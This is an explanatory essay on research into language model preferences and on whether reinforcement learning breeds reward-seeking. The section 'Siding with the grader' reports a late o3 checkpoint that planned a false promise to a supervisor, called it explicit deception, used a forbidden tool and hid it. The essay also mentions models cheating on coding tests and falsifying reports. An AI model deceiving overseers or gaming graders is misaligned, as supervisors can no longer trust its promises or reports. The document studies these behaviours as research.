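The percentages in this example are a sign of the second ranking. The model usually picks A over B and always picks B over C, yet it picks A over C only 60% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A single ranking with equal, independent noise in every outcome must meet this condition, because noise is less likely to reverse a choice between outcomes that are further apart.

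Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models for such violations. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which US city had more inhabitants, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, under four wordings, in both orders and with random labels. In nearly all cases the violations were larger than one ranking with equal noise could explain. They remained even within a single wording and order.

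That result doesn't quite rule out the function in *Utility Engineering*, which lets the utilities of some outcomes vary more than others. An outcome whose utility varies a lot can have a slightly higher average than a steady one, yet beat a third outcome less often than the steady one does. But under Thurstone's formula, the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so the more common choices can't form a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B's choices contained such a cycle. It usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

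Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws one of several rankings each time it compares two items, which can produce cycles much as a majority vote among drives does. If it draws ranking k, it chooses item i over item j with probability

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(θ_jk − θ_ik))

where θ_ik is the score of item i in ranking k, and α_k is the share of comparisons that the model settles by a coin toss. The researchers allowed up to five rankings and calculated an effective number, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The table shows this number for four of the models.

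| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |

A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas, which favored protecting children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. But describing the same model's choices about jokes took about three rankings, so a model with a single ranking on one subject may not have one on others. The highest estimates of the number of rankings are also less certain, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did poorly with five.

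Several rankings can reflect confusion about facts rather than several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts," which suits the moral dilemmas better than the cities, but we can't tell from the fitted rankings alone whether a model has conflicting values or is just confused. The researchers also didn't rule out noise that affects several items together. The mixture of rankings usually predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking with equal noise, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

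A trader could profit from either a mixture or a noisy ranking. Suppose the model in the 60/40 example owns A, and the trader offers to exchange it for B for a small fee, starting a new conversation whenever the model refuses. The model accepts 40% of the time. Once it has B, the trader offers to exchange it for A for another small fee, and the model accepts 60% of the time. After about four offers on average, the trader has collected two fees and the model has A again.

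If a model's choices are inconsistent because it has one ranking with noise, asking it each question several times and taking the most common answer recovers the ranking. If it has a mixture of rankings, the same method overrides the less common ones and may still leave a cycle in the choices.

### Rankings that appear only on average

A different test found little support for mixtures. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They used six sets of short stories, each with violations of about the same severity, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices, 12 per model. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option as the first token of its answer, rather than sampling answers.

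In 60% of the sets, the more common choices fitted one ranking. In 13%, they fitted one ranking and the model also chose consistently at least 90% of the time. A mixture of rankings fitted 22% of the sets. The mixture fitted less often than a single ranking, despite being more flexible, because it had to match the percentages, while the single-ranking test looked only at which option was more likely. For example, a model might pick x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z 60% of the time. Its more common choices follow the ranking x, y, z. But if each answer came from a ranking drawn from a mixture, at least 80% of the draws would have to put x above y and y above z, so the model would pick x over z at least 80% of the time, not 60%.

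Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 87% of the comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, a violation went from the worst of seven to the second least bad. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, which was nearly the same for all four. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

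This weakens the evidence from studies that average over order, including *Utility Engineering*. If a model picks x every time it comes first and 20% of the time it comes second, the average is a 60% preference for x, which describes neither case. Averaging may also help explain why mixtures did better in the earlier study. A mixture also fitted the same four models' averaged answers, and Chawla and colleagues' mixture didn't take wording or order into account. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity they found remained within a single wording and order, but some of the rankings they fitted may reflect how they asked the question.

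### Portfolios, hotel rooms and time to think

Models look much more consistent when the options are simple. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described only by an expected return and a measure of risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models rejected investments that were worse in both respects. A model that scores each investment by any fixed formula will choose transitively, but there is no equally obvious formula for comparing a betrayal with an act of cruelty.

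Their measure of transitivity also depends only on which option the model is more likely to choose, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one. The strength of preference changed when the researchers moved an option to a different position or added a third investment that was worse than the other two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable while their strength does not, and that changes in strength affect choices mainly when the model is close to indifferent.

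The strength of a preference matters more when a model has to name a price. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel room. They asked the models for the most this person would pay for one item, and separately for the price change that would make the person indifferent between two offers. If the value of an extra dollar is constant, one set of dollar values should fit both kinds of answer.

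For every model, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Ford and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that such values existed for all nine combinations of person and product. The best-fitting values differed from the models' average answers by 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9–44.9% for hotels. The answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored different offers in 2.1–12.5% of comparisons. So a ranking can have no cycles even when the amounts attached to it conflict.

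A trader could exploit such a conflict. Suppose an agent values room X at $200 and room Y at $260 when asked about each separately, but says Y is worth only $20 more than X when asked to compare them. The agent has booked Y. The trader gives it X and $25 in exchange for Y, buys X for $205, and then sells Y back for $255. Each trade looks good according to one of the agent's answers, but the agent ends up with the same room and $25 less. A system would be vulnerable to this only if it acted on both kinds of answer. The models in the study were also estimating someone else's preferences, so their mistakes don't show that their own preferences are inconsistent.

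Whether a model could reason before answering may explain some of the disagreement between studies. The moral-violation study and the investment study both looked at a model's first piece of text, before it could reason. *Sparks of Rationality* compared models with and without written reasoning on tests of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often and tended to maximize expected value, while those that answered at once often failed even basic tests. A prompt could still change what the reasoning models chose. One told to feel mild fear refused every gamble. An agent's preferences can therefore be orderly under each prompt but change from one prompt to another.

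### A preferred outcome as an incentive

Even a model with one ranking might not work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among policies and among numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

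The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. For each task, the researchers compared an entry written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged the entries without being shown what the sponsor would fund. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

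| Entry compared | Alternative | Share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| Writer described as "world-class" | Writer described as "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is close to chance. Larger differences in utility didn't lead to more wins overall, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The models didn't write better essays even when they could save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake.

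A defender of the fitted utility function could argue that effort has no downside for a model. A maximizer would then try as hard for a low-ranked outcome as for a high-ranked one, provided the low-ranked outcome was better than nothing, and its entries for the two would be equally good. But the models' entries improved when the researchers asked for maximum effort, even though funding for a children's hospital was at stake with or without that request. So it seems the models hadn't been doing their best for the hospital. Alternatively, they may have been trying to win without knowing what the judges wanted. The request for effort made their entries longer and their vocabulary richer, and the judges tended to favor both.

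The models may also have doubted that anyone would save the pandas. A reader raised this objection in the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the study. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes changed the models' work even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The second point is stronger, because a model might write a worse essay after reading about bioweapons without believing that a sponsor would pay for them.

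The post also reports that, contrary to the overall pattern, the entry for the higher-ranked outcome won more often where the difference in utility was greatest. The policies accounted for the whole effect, and Ackerman thinks the models did worse work for policies they ranked low. If so, that is slight evidence that a low ranking can reduce effort, even if a high ranking doesn't increase it.

The experiment is good evidence that these outcomes didn't motivate these models to write better. Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that misaligned preferences of this kind aren't necessarily a safety concern. That conclusion seems premature, because a preference can affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

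Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported this difference in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They measured how five leading models ranked 72 donation recipients, then asked the models in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give to. The advice closely followed the models' own rankings (correlations between 0.94 and 0.98), and the models refused to advise more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low. But the rankings had little effect on how well the models performed tasks. When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, although they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

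Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training a model to be helpful may suppress the influence of its preferences on its work, or the preferences may be only associations learned from text, strong enough to settle a choice but not to guide a plan. One could test this by repeating the experiment on versions of a model with different amounts of helpfulness training. If the training suppresses the preferences' influence, they should affect the work more in versions with less of that training.

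### What the fitted function predicts

A fitted utility function predicts a model's choices best when the new question resembles the ones used to fit it. The 94.4% accuracy was measured on more choices from the same lists. Donation advice was a similar task, because the model again chose between two named recipients. Predictions were worse when the model had to produce its own answer, and they failed when it had to write a better essay to get the outcome. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in economic games. Even in the final round, where models had no later moves to plan for, their choices differed from what their earlier answers predicted, most consistently in how much money they won for themselves.

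So a good fit to a utility function doesn't show that a model is goal-directed. A goal-directed agent that ranked saving pandas highly would try to save them by whatever means it had, including writing a better essay. The models ranked outcomes but didn't pursue the ones they ranked highly, roughly the opposite of an addict who pursues a drug without enjoying it. They did respond to a direct request for effort, so their instructions may predict their work better than their fitted utilities do.

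The fitted utilities can still reveal worrying preferences. *Utility Engineering* estimated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference the model may deny if asked. The later experiments suggest that a model with this ranking wouldn't write a worse grant abstract for an American hospital than for a Japanese one. But if someone asked it which of the two to fund, the ranking might well determine its advice.

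## Whether training merges conflicting drives into one goal

A language model that ranks outcomes without working for them might still acquire goals through more reinforcement learning. There are two opposed predictions about the result. One is that training leaves a system with many drives, each tied to the situations in which it earned reward. The other is that training on enough different tasks favors one strategy that works in all of them, such as figuring out what the grader wants and doing it. (A grader is the program or model that scores the answers.)

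### Drives tied to situations

The first prediction comes from shard theory, an account of learned values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. In this account, values are influences on decisions that particular contexts activate and that reward strengthens or weakens. In Turner's example, an AI has learned to grab trash whenever its trash detector fires near the center of its view. Such an AI needn't want a clean room. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing language models in similar terms.

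*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an online essay, argues from this picture that capable systems are unlikely to maximize one fixed utility function. Its main evidence is biological. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals survive and reproduce, but mammals value them for their own sake. Natural selection had a single criterion and still produced many values, so training for reward may do the same.

One commenter replies that humans are just the first species able to build a maximizer, so it isn't surprising that they aren't maximizers themselves. Another thinks that agents with changeable values could build one on purpose by putting a mind inside a loop that scores plans against a fixed goal. The essay's author answers that nobody knows how to design a capable system of that kind, because capable systems come from training and similar searches, which don't produce maximizers.

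A third commenter accepts shards but still expects goal-directed agents. On this view, an agent becomes more coherent as its shards stop interfering with each other, which is about as much as Grace's pressure toward coherence requires. The agent would resolve the conflicts it notices among things it cares about, but it wouldn't want a single utility function for everything, since adopting one would go against some of its present preferences.

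### How a trait spreads

A trait can spread in training because it earns reward, or only because it accompanies something that does, as goblins accompanied playfulness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers both cases with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each possible answer has a fixed amount of the trait, one training step changes the average amount by

T_{t+1} − T_t = Cov(ω_t, s)

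where T_t is the average before the step, s is the amount in a given answer, and ω_t is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

In a made-up example, 20% of a model's answers are playful. The model mentions creatures in 30% of its playful answers and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. If a training step doubles the playful share to 40%, the model mentions creatures in 15% of its answers, even though the reward didn't depend on them. In simulations from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, changing how the trait was distributed among the answers changed what happened to the trait but not how much the reward rose. Developers therefore can't tell from a rising score which traits are spreading, or why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers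 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common.

How fast a behavior spreads also depends on how common it is at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives this equation for a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt:

rate of change of L ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

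π is the share of answers that show the behavior, and L is the logarithm of its odds, π/(1 − π). The advantage g is how much the behavior's reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training setup. The last factor is tiny for a rare behavior because training can reinforce only what the model does. With the same constant g, a behavior that starts in 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer".

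The equation gives some support to shard theory. If a model's existing habits already earn full reward on their own tasks, a new strategy has no advantage there, so g is zero and training doesn't replace the habits.

Task variety may have the opposite effect. *Physics of RL*, an online post, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model trains for 12 rounds, split equally among its tasks. On each task, it can use a habit that works only there or a general strategy that works everywhere. Each round doubles the weights of the general strategy and the habit for that round's task. Every habit starts with 100 times the weight of the general strategy, and the model chooses between the two in proportion to their weights.

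| Number of tasks | Rounds per task | Final weight of each habit | Final weight of general strategy | How often the model uses the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 409,600 | 4,096 | 1% |
| 2 | 6 | 6,400 | 4,096 | 39% |
| 3 | 4 | 1,600 | 4,096 | 72% |
| 6 | 2 | 400 | 4,096 | 91% |

The general strategy gets all 12 rounds of practice regardless of the number of tasks, but each habit gets less practice as tasks are added. If the habits start with 1,000 times the weight, the general strategy needs six tasks instead of three to win at least half the choices. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it was very unlikely at first.

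The example leaves out the rich-get-richer effect, which would give the habits a larger lead, and it leaves the general strategy unspecified. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, a reader points out that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Doing what the user asked also works almost everywhere, and it is the strategy developers want. Reward-seeking does better only on tasks where the grader rewards something the user didn't ask for.

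### Siding with the grader

One of the o3 checkpoints (versions saved during training) received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. It answered 4. Such cases are suggestive, but usually a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its user do the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed:

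1. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as company memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law.
2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
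3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

If f is the style, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't) − (rate of f when the preferences are swapped)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader when the authorities conflict. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's taste might treat it as the users' taste too. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate an example.

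The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from one o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when two other authorities conflicted. So the training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

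They then replaced style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
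| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, a copy of the model from late in training recalled that leadership treated any broken promise as a failure. It reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, planned to make the promise and break it, called this "explicit deception", and then went ahead. A second experiment, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

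Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap on one style choice rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general strategy of pleasing the grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The increase was clear on short Python problems and in the promise test, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. A drive tied to certain contexts would produce this pattern, although the copies may also have failed to recall the fictional documents in some settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model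 on a given kind of input, rather than of the model in general.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) did not replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. That might be because Olmo's training differed from o3's. The method is also hard to get working, and Højmark's team warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup.

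### Consistent errors and scattered ones

If training were merging a model's drives, its mistakes might become more consistent, because they would all serve the same goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, tests this by giving models the same problem repeatedly and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, while variance is a tendency to pick different answers on different attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. A high share suggests failures that resemble industrial accidents, while a low share suggests steady pursuit of the wrong objective.

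When models reasoned for longer, variance made up a larger share of their error, even on questions of similar difficulty. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were as scattered as those of smaller models, or more so. In a simplified artificial setting, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

These results count against the idea that scale alone makes a model consistently pursue one objective. But the share of error that comes from variance can rise without the answers becoming more scattered. Suppose the right answer is 100, and a small model answers 102 half the time and 106 the other half. Its average is 104, so its squared bias is 16, its variance is 4, and variance makes up 20% of its total error of 20. A larger model that answers 99 or 103 equally often has the same variance but a squared bias of only 1, so variance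 makes up 80% of its total error of 5. The larger model is as consistent as the smaller one, and its error is lower because its bias is lower.

Bias is also an imperfect sign of a goal. A model that always answered 48 to Anthropic's triangle problem would show pure bias, but it would have memorized a label rather than pursued an objective. A model with the goal of failing a test would show a lot of variance if it failed differently each time. To tell whether scattered failures serve a common goal, one would have to examine their effects as well as whether the answers match.

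A more controlled experiment found that reinforcement learning does reduce scatter. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small language models trained on 9 million puzzle games in which the player had to weigh a familiar move against new evidence. At first the models hedged between the two, like the play in their training games. After reinforcement learning, they switched more often when switching helped and less often when it didn't. Reinforcement learning had this effect only if the models already tried the right move sometimes. Such decisiveness is compatible with shard theory, since a model can be decisive in each situation and still have different drives in different situations.

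Selection among whole versions of a model could even preserve a conflict. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), all copies of an agent face the same state of the world, which in each generation rewards one of two objectives, and only the copies that chose the rewarded one survive. Suppose the first objective is rewarded in 70% of generations. A single copy is most likely to survive if it always pursues that one. But if all copies do so, the line dies out the first time the other objective is rewarded. The line grows fastest in the long run if each copy pursues the first objective with 70% probability. Ordinary training, which adds up rewards over many separate tasks, gives a mixture no such advantage.

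### Rewarding good conduct in a small share of training

If drives stay confined to the situations that produced them, training in one situation should have little effect on behavior in unrelated ones. Earlier research found that some bad behavior does spread. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied whether good behavior spreads too. They added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run at OpenAI. This training used realistic conversations in which the user's situation put the trait under pressure.

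The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and cheating for reward, than a baseline with the same amount of training. Training only on health conversations improved conduct in other fields, and training without any health or science conversations improved answers about health. The resulting model was also less affected by prompts to adopt a harmful persona, but remained just as responsive to prompts asking for helpful health answers.

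The researchers also tried to teach models to give bad medical advice. The model with beneficial-trait training resisted better, especially outside health, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. The resistance may therefore come partly from reinforcement learning in general.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

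The spread from health to other subjects is hard to reconcile with a version of shard theory in which every drive activates only in contexts similar to the one where it formed. It is compatible with the theory's general claim, because the context that activates a drive can be as broad as "someone is relying on my answer." It also doesn't show that the model has a single goal. Truthfulness and concern for welfare may both have become stronger and still conflict when the truth would hurt someone.

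It is also unclear whether the training spread honesty or skill at recognizing what graders of conduct reward. Benchmarks can't easily separate the two, because a reward-seeker that recognizes a test of honesty will give honest answers. Applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to both of OpenAI's models could settle this. If the beneficial-trait model stayed honest even after learning that its grader rewarded deception, while the baseline did not, the training would have produced more than skill at pleasing graders.

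### One strategy everywhere or one goal

Researchers could test the prediction about variety directly by training several copies of a model with the same amount of computation but different numbers of tasks, then measuring the grader gap in each, both on tasks like those in training and on very different ones. Under shard theory, we would expect the gap to depend heavily on how familiar the situation is. If varied training favors a general strategy, the gap should grow with the number of tasks and appear in unfamiliar situations too. The o3 results can't settle this because the checkpoints differed in how much training they had.

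Even a large gap everywhere would not show that the model had one goal in the sense the coherence argument requires. Suppose a model always tries to get the highest score on the task in front of it. It follows one strategy everywhere, but it has no reason to accept a lower score on one task to gain more on another. It resembles Laibson's series of traders, with a separate self for each task looking after its own interests, except that these selves don't care about later ones at all. Training that scores each task separately doesn't reward a model for doing worse on one task to do better on another.

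A model could also please graders for instrumental reasons, such as to keep developers from modifying it. That would require a goal that extends beyond the current task. The contrastive method doesn't distinguish this model from one that values the grader's approval for its own sake, because both change their behavior when they learn that the grader wants something different. A test that distinguishes them would have to let the model accept a lower score now in exchange for a benefit after the current task, such as a better score on a future task or a lower chance of modification.

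A drive can lead a model to pursue an aim competently within a single task, whether or not the drive is part of a larger goal. The late o3 checkpoint made a false promise, used the forbidden tool and did not disclose it, all to finish a piece of code. The same model might aim mostly for a user's approval in conversation and for passing tests when it writes programs, and plan well for both. It would violate the coherence argument's conclusion if the two drives assigned different values to the same outcomes, but this would not make a supervisor who relied on its promise any safer.
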